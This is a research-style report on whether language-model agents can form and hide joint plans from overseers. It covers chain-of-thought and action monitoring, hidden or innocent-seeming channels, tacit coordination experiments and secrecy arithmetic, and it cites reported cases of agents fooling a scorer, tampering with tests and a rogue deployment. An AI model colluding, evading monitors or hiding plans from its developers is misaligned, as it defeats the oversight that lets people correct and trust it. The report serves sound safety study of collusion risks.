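# Can AI agents carry out covert joint plans? The capabilities required and how to test for them

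## What counts as a covert joint plan

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, running in a loop with tools. The model reads a task and writes a command. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next command. The loop repeats until the model finishes the task or the budget runs out. An agent can use a terminal to edit files and run programs, or a browser and an account to order goods. Companies now run many such agents side by side, and AI safety researchers have begun to ask whether agents could pursue a plan together and hide it from the people responsible for them.

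### Agents, copies and overseers

Each running copy of a model is an instance. Two instances of one model share the same weights (the numbers set by training), but each has its own task and its own context (the text it has read and written so far), and ordinarily neither can see the other's. Running another instance of a model costs very little compared with training it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) notes that a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. It also gives reasons why a single principal (whoever an agent acts for) would put several agents on one job. Parts of the job may have to happen at the same time in different places, the whole may be too complex for one agent to manage, or the principal may want other agents to carry on if one fails. Developers also launch thousands of instances to test or train a model.

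Many current agents use reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length in text, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). An agent has to work out a complicated plan somewhere, and if it does so in writing, overseers can read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Overseers can also examine the prompt, the agent's actions, its final output and its neural activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it computes (*Monitoring Monitorability*).

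*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that language models commonly review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. It adds that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that developers run inside their own companies, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), and developers often build those monitors from their own internal models. The monitor may therefore be closely related to the model it oversees.

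### What makes a plan joint

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* begins with an example from John Searle. When it starts to rain, people scattered about a park all run to the only shelter. In a second version, they are dancers making the same movements in a piece written for that park. Only the dancers are doing something together, though the movements alone don't distinguish the two cases. Searle thinks the difference lies in what they intend.

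Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, has worked for three decades on what that difference consists in. He understands an intention by its work in planning. Someone who intends to visit Boston has to find a means of getting there, has to drop options that would rule the visit out, and does not reopen the matter without new information. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds shared intention out of such individual intentions. If Ann and Ben share an intention to travel to Boston together, then on his account:

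1. Each intends that the two of them travel there together.
2. Each intends that this happen partly by way of the other's intention, so that the intentions interlock. If Ann means to bring Ben along in the boot of her car, she fails this condition.
3. Each intends that their sub-plans mesh and that they respond to one another on the way.
4. Each keeps the intention, other things equal, if and only if the other does.
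5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

The mesh condition allows Ann and Ben to have different reasons for going and to leave details open. It rules out conflicting plans, like those of the couple in the encyclopedia's example who both intend to paint the house, one of them green all over and the other purple all over. The openness condition has become weaker. An earlier version, which the course notes Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science quote, required common knowledge, meaning that each knows, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Bratman's 2022 version requires only that each party be able to find out, from evidence, what the other has in mind.

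He offers the five conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary, so a group that lacks one of them might still act together in some other way. He also allows that the more elaborate contents may be tacit, consisting only of dispositions to track what the other is doing and adjust to it. Both points make the account easier to apply to software, and the second lets a tester look for those dispositions without settling whether the agent has a mind.

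Persistence is the easiest condition to check. The tester tells one agent that its partner has dropped out and watches whether it carries on. To test for mesh, the tester changes the partner's sub-plan halfway through, or makes the partner's task harder, and sees whether the agent rearranges its own work or comes to help, as Ann would with Ben's luggage. Openness is at least as easy to establish for agents as for people, since a developer can search each instance's context for the point at which it learned of its partner's part. (No finite text could show common knowledge in the sense of an endless series of "I know that you know", but Bratman's later wording does not require that.) Interlock is harder to test because it requires a situation in which an agent could get the same result by tricking its partner, and a record of whether it preferred the partner's willing participation. None of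 these tests can show whether an agent intends that "we" do something in the full sense in which a person does. They reveal only the pattern of planning that such an intention would produce, which is the part that matters to someone worried about the outcome.

Rival accounts offer less that a tester can check. Searle treats collective intention as a basic attitude that does not reduce to individual intentions, and he thinks a person could have it while hallucinating the partners. Margaret Gilbert requires a joint commitment that no party may modify or leave without the others' agreement. Bratman replies that such obligations are common but not essential, and imagines a string quartet whose members, as readers of Ayn Rand, insist that they owe one another nothing but still play together.

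In this report, a joint plan is a plan in which each party acts partly because it expects the others to do their part. An agent "expects" this if different information about what the others will do would change its own conduct. This definition is weaker than Bratman's account because it leaves out interlock. Like his account, it does not require the parties to exchange promises, and they need not have sent one another any message. It still requires more than mutual prediction. In a case Bratman borrows from Gilbert, strangers on a crowded pavement each step aside, expecting the others to do the same. They are not walking together, and none of them has a "part", because there is no common result for their steps to contribute to.

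### Three things that resemble a joint plan

Copies of one model may all misbehave in the same way without a joint plan. They have the same weights and often nearly the same instructions, so if one instance finds that it can pass a test by tampering with it, a hundred others may find the same thing within the hour. Their behaviour is then correlated because it has a common cause, a possibility that Hammond and colleagues raise for AI agents in particular. Testers can check for this by running one copy alone. If it still cheats, the others were not its reason for cheating. A borderline case is an instance that might reason that the other copies are so like it that they will choose as it does, and act on that basis. If it is aiming for a result that needs all of them, it is relying on what it expects the others to do, so the plan is joint even though none of them have communicated.

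Choices can also converge because everyone faces the same incentives. Searle's example is a graduating class of business students who have all read Adam Smith. Each intends to pursue his own interest, believes that doing so is his way of helping humanity, and believes that the others think the same. Searle denies that they act collectively, and uses the case against definitions that require only matching intentions and mutual belief. Agents that all take the same shortcut because the same scoring rule rewards it are like these students, since each would take it whatever the others did.

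In practice, obedience is the most important thing to distinguish from a joint plan, because developers often arrange agents in a hierarchy in which one assigns tasks to the rest. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) restricts its theory to groups without asymmetric authority, such as two people singing a duet or taking a walk together. It excludes an orchestra with a conductor and a school trip under a teacher. An agent that carries out a step only because another agent told it to, and would as readily have done the opposite, is carrying out someone else's plan. The encyclopedia gives a human equivalent, a graduate student who does rocket research on money that the United States provided to win the space race, but who cares only about his career and his mortgage. A subordinate can still be a party to a joint plan if it knows the aim, repairs the plan when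 it goes wrong and stops when its partners stop. One scheming agent with a thousand merely obedient ones under it could also do great damage, but this would require the ability to command them rather than an ability among the agents to agree on a plan.

### Collusion beside miscoordination and conflict

The owner of several agents usually wants them to carry out a joint plan. Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by whether cooperation was desirable and how far the agents' objectives coincide. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but fail to work together. In an experiment for their survey, one copy of GPT-3.5 received further training on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes,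 compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. In conflict, the agents have different goals and reach an outcome that could be improved for at least one of them without making any of the others worse off. War and overfishing are examples.

Collusion is unwanted cooperation. Unlike miscoordination and conflict, it occurs when agents succeed in working together. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems become better at communicating and reasoning about one another, but they warn that the same improvements may make conflict and collusion worse. They also note that many AI safety proposals have one system check or oppose another, and so rely on the two not cooperating.

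Their survey describes collusion, in its general sense, as secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others, and concedes that no universal definition exists. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) uses a broader one, cooperative behaviour that is undesired, and illustrates it with firms that fix prices or rig bids. The more formal attempts differ over secrecy, intention and harm. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, go back to a definition that Foxabbott and colleagues proposed in 2023. Foxabbott's group found three elements in ordinary usage (secret agreement, intention, and mutual benefit at others' expense) and kept only the last, on the grounds that the harm is the same whether or not anyone hides it, and that one should not assume intent in an artificial system. In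 their version a joint policy π′, a complete rule for what every agent does, is weakly collusive relative to another policy π if

U_j(π′) > U_j(π) for every colluder j, and U_i(π′) < U_i(π) for every victim i,

where U is each agent's payoff. It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both policies are Nash equilibria, arrangements in which no agent gains by changing its conduct alone.

Rose and colleagues object that this still relies on intention. Comparing payoffs requires knowing what each agent values, and it is unclear whether language models have coherent values. The victim may also be an outsider rather than one of the players. Their own definition has three parts. First, the members of a group have communicated, whether directly, through intermediaries or by observing one another's past actions. Second, each then takes an action that an outside party, such as the platform's operator,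 counts as harmful. Third, no member would have taken that action without the communication. Testing the third part requires rerunning the episode without the messages, which is often impossible, so in practice they use a correlation between communication and harm. This correlation cannot distinguish agents that cheated because they had communicated from agents that communicated and then cheated for unrelated reasons.

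Foxabbott's group seems right about secrecy, and Rose's group about judging harm from outside. Collusion, then, is cooperation between agents against the interests or rules of those they act for or are judged by. It can be open or covert, and a covert plan isn't always collusion. For example, two assistants that arrange a surprise party for their user hide a joint plan from her, but the plan probably isn't against her interests.

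### Covert toward whom

A plan is covert in relation to a particular party, such as the developer, the user, an automated grader or another agent, and it can be hidden from one of these but plain to another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the OpenAI agents that coordinated in July 2026 were trying to fool an automated scorer. They left their reasoning about it in chains of thought that the company could read. Whether a plan is covert also depends on when it is examined. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the AI Security Institute, divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. A plan that a monitor misses during use may still be plain to an investigator who reads the logs later.

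Covert plans also differ in what the agents hide. Agents may hide that they are communicating at all. Rose and colleagues trace this idea to a 1984 thought experiment about prisoners who must plot under a warden's eye, and Motwani and colleagues formalised the threat for language models in 2024. To catch a hidden channel, an overseer has to search places where no conversation should be. Agents may instead let the overseer see that messages pass but make them unreadable, which hides the plan but reveals that there is something to hide. An overseer can counter this with a simple rule that agents must write so that people can follow. Or agents may let the overseer read every word and hide only the purpose of the messages. This is the hardest of the three for a monitor that reads text, because it already has all the text and must still infer what the agents are planning.

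Four short cases show where these definitions draw the line.

Two copies of a coding model, running in separate sandboxes, each rewrite the test that should grade their own program and hide the change from the grader. Both act covertly, but they have no joint plan, because each would have done the same if the other had not existed.

Two shops might let software set their prices and see those prices rise together, although the programs never exchange messages. If each program is only responding to the same rise in demand, this is convergence. If each keeps its price high only as long as it expects the other to do the same, both contribute to a shared result, and they have a joint plan of the kind economists call tacit collusion. Researchers suspect this happened in the German petrol market after stations there adopted pricing algorithms. Rose and colleagues could also count such a case, since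 they treat observing past actions as communication. The plan is hardly covert, because every customer can see the prices, but an observer cannot tell from the prices why each program keeps them high.

Several agents might find a shared folder that no monitor covers and use it to plan, in plain English, how to get around a rule. Their plan is joint and it is collusion, but whether it is covert depends on why they use the folder. If they would write the same things under observation, the plan is merely unobserved. If they chose the folder because no one reads it, or would leave once someone did, the plan is covert toward whoever runs the monitor. In both cases the rule gets broken and the remedy is to start reading the folder, but only the agents that chose it for its privacy have given any evidence that they can hide.

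In the last case, one agent writes code and another reviews it, and they discuss the code in a channel that their developer set up and monitors. There they agree to let a known flaw through, using remarks that read like an ordinary review. This is a covert joint plan in the full sense, and also collusion, even though the agents use no forbidden channel and every message is legible. It is also the most demanding case for the agents, because each has to make its meaning clear to its partner while judging how a third party will read the same message.

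### Capability, propensity and opportunity

The folder and the code review require different things of the agents and of their surroundings, so it helps to separate capability (what a system can do), propensity (what it tends to do) and opportunity (what its surroundings let it do). The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by the evaluation group METR, similarly sorts its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). METR examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one that would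 be hard to shut down. It expected that agents would be able to make rogue deployments substantially harder to shut down within months.

The same distinction between capability and opportunity applies to failed plans. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion among language-model agents, separates signs of collusion in a group's messages from the group's effect on the outcome. A group may discuss colluding but not affect the outcome because its members coordinate badly, because no useful collusive action is available, or because a countermeasure stops them. Only bad coordination shows a lack of capability. In the other two cases the agents lacked opportunity, and the same group might succeed under a different configuration.

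The question of capability is whether a group of language-model agents, given the propensity and opportunity to pursue a joint plan, could carry it out and keep it from a named party. The agents would have to settle on a common course of action, keep it secret, hold one another to it, divide the work, and deal with any humans whose help or ignorance the plan requires. Propensity and opportunity still affect what can be inferred from observing a group. Carrying out a covert plan shows that a group is able to, at least with those partners in that setting. If a group has never done so, it may be unable to, or it may have lacked a reason or a chance to try, and watching it for longer will not by itself reveal which.

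## Agreeing on an action without talking

Agents that intend to act together have to agree on an action. They could exchange messages, but an overseer could read them, and instances in separate sandboxes may be unable to send any. It therefore matters how well agents can coordinate by guessing what the others will do. People are good at this, and research on language models borrows heavily from research on people.

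### Focal points and conventions

The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two had no chance to arrange it. He told the Richmond Fed that he wanted to find out whether people could coordinate without communicating. Many of the students, according to the American Economic Association, chose the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called an answer like this a focal point, the option that parties who cannot talk expect one another to pick. Grand Central at noon is a good choice even if it suits neither person, because each can guess that the other will think of it.

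In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis examined recurring problems of this kind, such as which side of the road to drive on. He described a convention as a regularity in behavior that nearly everyone follows, expects others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as the others do, although a different regularity would have worked as well. Precedent sustains a convention because if everyone kept left yesterday, keeping left stands out today, and nobody has to discuss it.

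In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) studied such problems in the laboratory using pure coordination games. Players in these games get the same payoff whichever option they match on, so only the names of the options can guide them. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* cites their work among the experiments that established how well names help people coordinate.

In a later experiment, from 2010, Bardsley and the same three economists tried to separate what people like from what they expect others to choose. They gave lists of options to about 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some were told to pick an option, some to guess what a randomly assigned partner would pick, and some to try to choose the same option as their partner. One Nottingham list offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. When people were only picking, two random participants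 would have matched about 29% of the time. When they were trying to coordinate, they overwhelmingly chose money, and the figure rose to about 87%. These percentages are calculated from scores that Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) report in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, where they reran the experiment with language models.

### The arithmetic of matching

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and ordinarily draws one at random, so two instances with the same prompt can answer differently. Suppose that a model picks option i with probability p_i. Two instances both pick option i with probability p_i × p_i, and adding this up over the options gives the chance that they match:

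P(match) = Σ p_i²

For two different models, where the second picks option i with probability q_i, the chance is Σ p_i q_i.

If a model picks one of five options with probability 0.8 and each of the other four with probability 0.05, two instances make the same choice with probability 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65. Ten instances all agree with probability 0.8¹⁰ + 4 × 0.05¹⁰, or only about 11%. For all ten to agree 90% of the time, the model would have to pick its preferred option with a probability of about 99%. If a second model has an equally strong preference for a different option, the two models match about 9% of the time, less than the 20% they would get by choosing uniformly at random.

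Some plans can succeed without unanimity. If only six of the ten instances need to pick the favourite, they succeed about 97% of the time. A covert plan can often tolerate fewer exceptions, because one instance that acts differently may expose the others.

The formulas assume that the instances draw independently from the same probabilities. Different prompts change those probabilities, and even reordering a list can. If a developer sets the model to always give its most probable answer, instances with identical prompts will nearly always match. They match because they share a model and a prompt, so this is weak evidence of a joint plan. A tester wants to know how much the match rate rises when the agents have a reason to match.

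### Language models in matching games

Aharon's group put the 14 questions from Amsterdam and the 14 from Nottingham to more than 20 models. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 times for each of three random orderings of the options. The main analysis pools seven models whose weights are public: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss. If n answers include m_j for option j, the chance that two of them, taken at random, are the same is

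CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / n(n − 1).

This is the sum of squares again, estimated from a sample. Multiplying it by the number of options gives a normalised score. Random choice would give a score of about 1, and a perfect score with five options is 5.

With all seven models pooled, the models beat people at "pick". Their lead shrank at "guess" and "coordinate". They stayed competitive on the Amsterdam questions and clearly lost to people on the Nottingham ones. They did better when Aharon and colleagues pooled only models from one family, as the arithmetic would suggest, since a family is more likely to share its favourites. The average scores within two families were:

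| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The paper emphasises that models often match or outperform people. The rise in scores from "pick" to "coordinate" is more informative than the headline scores, because it shows what agents do differently when they have a partner to match. People gained 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while Llama gained 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen gained 0.15 both times. On the champagne and chocolate question, the pooled models matched about 56% of the time when picking and 54% when trying to coordinate. Most of their agreement therefore seems to come from shared taste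 rather than from expectations about what a partner would choose.

The models' mistakes also support this. When choosing among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people converged on Florida, while the models tended to take whichever came first. The first item is a good focal point for two copies that read the same list, but the experimenters had shuffled the lists. When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly settled on 2000, whereas many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. The prompts described the partner only as another language model, so no instance knew whether it faced a copy of itself. Copies with identical prompts could probably do better than these scores suggest.

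More reasoning did not help. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option anyway. A line of shared context helped much more. When models were told that they and their partner came from Nottingham, they nearly always chose Saturday night from a list of times of the week, and matched about 95% of the time. Without that context, models and people coordinated poorly with each other. On the Nottingham questions, a mixed sample of people and GPT-oss-120B scored 0.87 lower at "coordinate" than people alone.

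Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players each choose which of them should get each disc on a board. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Pairs of people earned about 51 points between them, and pairs in which one player was a language model earned about 61. Two players who each claimed every disc would have lost about 42. GPT-oss-120B played much like a fixed strategy that gives each disc to the nearer player, and it did considerably better than the 20B version.

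In a last experiment, models predicted from a map where missing hikers had been found. Prompts about salient terrain reduced the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres in the 36 cases that GPT-5.5 had classed as focal, but by only 11 metres across all 65 cases. The experiment tests whether a model knows what draws people's attention, but it is weak evidence about coordination because the hikers were not trying to match anyone's guess.

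### What repetition adds

Agents that choose only once cannot correct a mismatch. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested agents over repeated rounds. In each round, two agents from a group of 24 each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five rounds, including its partners' choices. The prompt instructed each agent to maximise its own points and did not mention that a larger group existed.

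With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. If 24 agents chose among ten letters at random, they would all agree about once in 10²³ attempts, so nearly all of this agreement came from the feedback. The agents followed a simple rule. In a two-letter version with Llama 3.1, they kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure.

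Repetition can also produce a preference that no agent shows alone. In the two-letter version, Llama 3.1 began with no significant preference between Q and M. But after failing with M and then Q, an agent chose M next in 85% of cases, while after failing with Q and then M, it chose Q in only 45%. The groups drifted towards M. A developer who tested only one instance's first move would not have predicted this drift.

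Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. At 2%, one such agent in a group of about fifty could change what all the others did.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, removed both the points and the memory. Their agents started evenly split between two meaningless labels. One agent at a time saw a list of what all the others currently supported and stated which label it wanted to support. The researchers kept swapping the labels at random, so that a liking for one letter could not settle the matter. For nearly every model, the chance of choosing the first option followed one curve,

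P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the first option's lead, from −1 when nobody supports it to 1 when everybody does. The number β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. At β = 0 an agent ignores the others, and below β = 1 no lasting majority forms.

When everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. De Marzo and colleagues derive the threshold for full agreement as the point where this number falls to one. That happens when β is half the natural logarithm of N, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. β usually falls as groups grow, so each model has a size limit beyond which full agreement becomes very unlikely. They put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though the GPT-4 Turbo result at 1,000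 agents comes from a single run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tried. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the limit rose steeply with capability, so current models may well manage larger groups.

The study appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2026. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo said it shows that a basic ingredient is in place, but not that agents can work together on complex tasks. Each agent could also see every other agent's current choice, so the agents were not isolated from one another.

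Agents can use feedback to agree on an action even when no option stands out at the start, but they need to see the results of their choices and be able to keep trying after early failures. If the first mismatch in a covert plan sets off an alarm, they can't try again. They could still use a convention they had formed during ordinary work, where mismatches do little harm.

### Acting at the same moment

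Some plans require each party to act only if the others are acting too. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses such a case, the coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped on opposite hills with an enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, and either one loses if he attacks alone. They have no plan yet, and can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture.

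General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn. A will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends a confirmation. But B knows that A is waiting for the confirmation, so B will not attack without knowing that it arrived, and A has to confirm that too. No number of messages is enough. Suppose some number were, and take the smallest. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the receiver must attack even if the message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, so the number was not the smallest, which is a contradiction.

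The generals lack common knowledge. Each message adds one level of "A knows that B knows", and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels. Making a fact common knowledge can let people work out something new, even if they each knew the fact already. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and asks whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both say no. Alice can now work out that she is muddy, because if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes. Without the announcement, neither would find out, however many times their father asked.

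Halpern and Moses prove that when messages may fail to arrive, nothing becomes common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without them. Guaranteed delivery doesn't solve the problem if its timing is uncertain. If a message takes either no time or one second to arrive, each further level of knowledge (A knows that B knows, and so on) takes another second. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the agents never reach it.

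Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that for certain players even fifty confirmations are not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* calls the players Lizzi and Joanna. Action A is right in one situation, which has a probability of 0.51, and action B is right in the other. Only Lizzi learns which situation holds. If it is the second, her computer emails Joanna's, and the two computers automatically confirm each other's messages until one is lost. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost. A player who chooses B alone loses more than each player gains when both choose B.

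If Joanna receives nothing, the first situation is more likely, and she chooses A. Suppose Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message was lost, with probability ε, or the reply was, with probability (1 − ε)ε. A lost message is slightly more likely, and in that case Joanna chooses A, so B is too risky for Lizzi. The same argument applies to Joanna after one message, then to Lizzi after two, and so on. They choose A however many messages get through, even though both know that B would be better. They could do better with less communication. If the computers sent only the first message, Joanna could choose B whenever it arrived, and Lizzi could accept the small risk that it had not. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result still holds with more realistic timing and in some larger groups.

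These results depend on assumptions that often fail for language-model agents. Halpern and Moses rule out a guaranteed joint attack, but they note that the generals can arrange one that succeeds with high probability if messages usually arrive. An agent willing to run a small risk needs no more than that. Rubinstein's players face a heavy loss for acting alone and follow the chain of reasoning to its end. Agents that lose little by acting alone, or that stop reasoning after a few steps, may simply choose B. (Whether a partner would gain by backing out is a separate matter.)

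The generals also start without a plan, as *A computer scientist looks at game theory* states explicitly, but copies of one model may start with one. Halpern and Moses allow for information that the parties have when they enter the system, and a disposition trained into the weights is such information. If each copy is disposed to act on a certain cue, and all of them see it, they can act together without sending messages. A shared clock can serve as the cue, since everyone who can see it knows when it strikes five. The copies still need grounds to believe that the others are copies and have seen the cue. Each also draws its answer at random, so the calculation of how likely they are to match still applies.

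A shared, persistent record removes much of the remaining difficulty. In Halpern and Moses's model, if the parties know exactly what is in a common memory, anything one of them knows is common knowledge. Real agents fall short of this because they read a shared file or message board, like the one in the OpenAI case of July 2026, at different times. An agent that posts a plan does not know who has read it until the others reply. But the post doesn't get lost, agents that arrive later can read the whole exchange, and if the plan names a starting time, everyone has until then to read it.

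## Keeping a plan secret among many agents

Agents that agree on a plan through a message board leave a record that anyone else who opens the board can read. Every agent that reads a post can act on it, but can also pass it on to a human. Keeping the plan secret therefore depends on every member, and even a group of very capable agents may fail because of one of them.

### What each member has to get right

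To keep a plan secret, each agent needs a fairly accurate idea of what its developer records, who reads the records, and how soon. An agent that underestimates this monitoring gives the plan away, and one that overestimates it may never propose a plan at all.

An agent recruiting for a secret plan also has to tell likely partners from likely informers before it reveals anything they could report. If 2% of agents would report a proposal to break the rules, an agent that approaches 50 others at random has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of meeting at least one that reports it, even if every recruit keeps the secret. Human conspirators face the same risk. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) quotes researchers on accounting fraud who note that someone who was only invited to join a fraud may report it. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026)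 found that some frontier models can recognise a fellow schemer in a discussion that a monitor is reading.

Finally, every member must keep the plan secret through all later tasks and questions, for as long as the plan needs protection. An agent could disclose it, on purpose or by accident, by alerting the developer, answering honestly when a user asks what it is doing, or leaving a revealing comment in a file.

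### Secret societies and price-fixers

In the early 1900s the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued that a secret society is held together by its members' confidence in one another's ability to keep quiet. He thought this confidence was unusually hard to justify, because people can observe a partner's energy or intelligence, but a betrayal may take only one careless moment. Societies tried to make silence a habit. The Pythagoreans required novices to keep silent for years. The druids of Gaul kept their doctrine in songs and forbade members to write them down, so learning them could take twenty years.

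Language-model agents can't keep a plan secret by memorizing it instead of writing it down, as the druids did with their teachings. Apart from what it learned in training, an instance can recall only what is in its context or in files it can open, and a developer can read both.

Simmel also distinguished societies whose existence is secret from those, like the Freemasons, that are publicly known but hide their membership or purposes. Discovery often destroys the first kind, while the Freemasons could carry on after a secret got out. Agents that plot in an unsanctioned channel are more vulnerable than those that plot within their assigned conversations, because an overseer who finds the channel can shut it. If a plan is discovered in an assigned conversation, the agents may still have a reason to keep talking.

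One remedy is to limit what each member knows. Simmel describes the Omladina, a Czech secret order that came to light in a court case in 1893. Its leaders were called "thumbs" and "fingers". Each thumb chose four fingers, who knew one another but no other fingers, and only the first thumb knew all the other thumbs. A finger who talked could therefore betray only a handful of people. The drawback was that every undertaking had to pass down the chain from the first thumb.

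In 1993, Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner studied the same problem in price-fixing among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s. The case involved 40 manufacturers and more than 20 product lines, according to openscienceASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*. Geis writes in *White Collar Crime* that several vice-presidents of General Electric and Westinghouse were among the defendants in a Philadelphia courtroom in February 1961.

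Baker and Faulkner reconstructed who had dealt with whom in three of the conspiracies. Laboratory research on small groups suggested that simple tasks go fastest when all information passes through one person. Fixing the prices of switchgear and transformers was fairly simple, yet those conspirators used decentralised networks, which were less efficient but easier to conceal. Turbines were custom-built and hard to price, so the conspirators there did centralise. Dealing directly with many co-conspirators raised an individual's chance of conviction, since each of them could later testify.

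A group that keeps a plan secret faces what criminologists call the trade-off between efficiency and security. More contact between members lets the group act faster and repair its mistakes, but it also means that more members could reveal the plan and that each could reveal more of it. A shared message board gives up about as much security for efficiency as a group can, because a single reader can learn the entire plan and the name of every account that has posted.

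### How one leak becomes likely

Suppose that each of N members discloses the plan with probability p, independently of the rest. All of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one disclosure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose each agent has a 0.5% chance (p) of disclosing the plan and there are 700 agents (N), roughly the number that took part in the July 2026 attack according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer. The chance that at least one agent discloses the plan is then about 97%. With the same p, that chance passes 50% at 139 agents. Keeping it to 5% with 700 agents would require a p of about 1 in 14,000.

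The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, applied this reasoning to human conspiracies. He treats p as each person's chance of exposing the secret in a year, by whistle-blowing or by mistake, and assumes that one leak is enough. In a group of constant size, the chance of exposure within t years is then

L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it broke, and he solved for the smallest p consistent with that assumption.

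| Scandal | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00041% |
| Tuskegee syphilis experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00042% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. This conclusion depends heavily on the value of p, the chance that any one conspirator exposes the plot in a given year. With the FBI figure, 1,000 conspirators have a 66% chance of exposure within five years. With the PRISM figure, they have only about a 10% chance within 25 years. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the equations for groups whose size changes over time and did not change his conclusions.

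Hagen objects that Grimes calibrated the model only on conspiracies that came to light, and nobody knows how many did not. He also objects that Grimes counted whole workforces as conspirators. In the three scandals, this makes p too low and so makes secrets look easier to keep, as Grimes intended. But when Grimes applies the model to a faked moon landing, counting everyone raises the estimated chance of exposure. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had to be in on it, that chance reaches 95% in under four years. Hagen thinks that perhaps a few hundred would have been in a position to reveal the truth. With 300 people, the formula gives about a 6% chance of exposure after fifty years.

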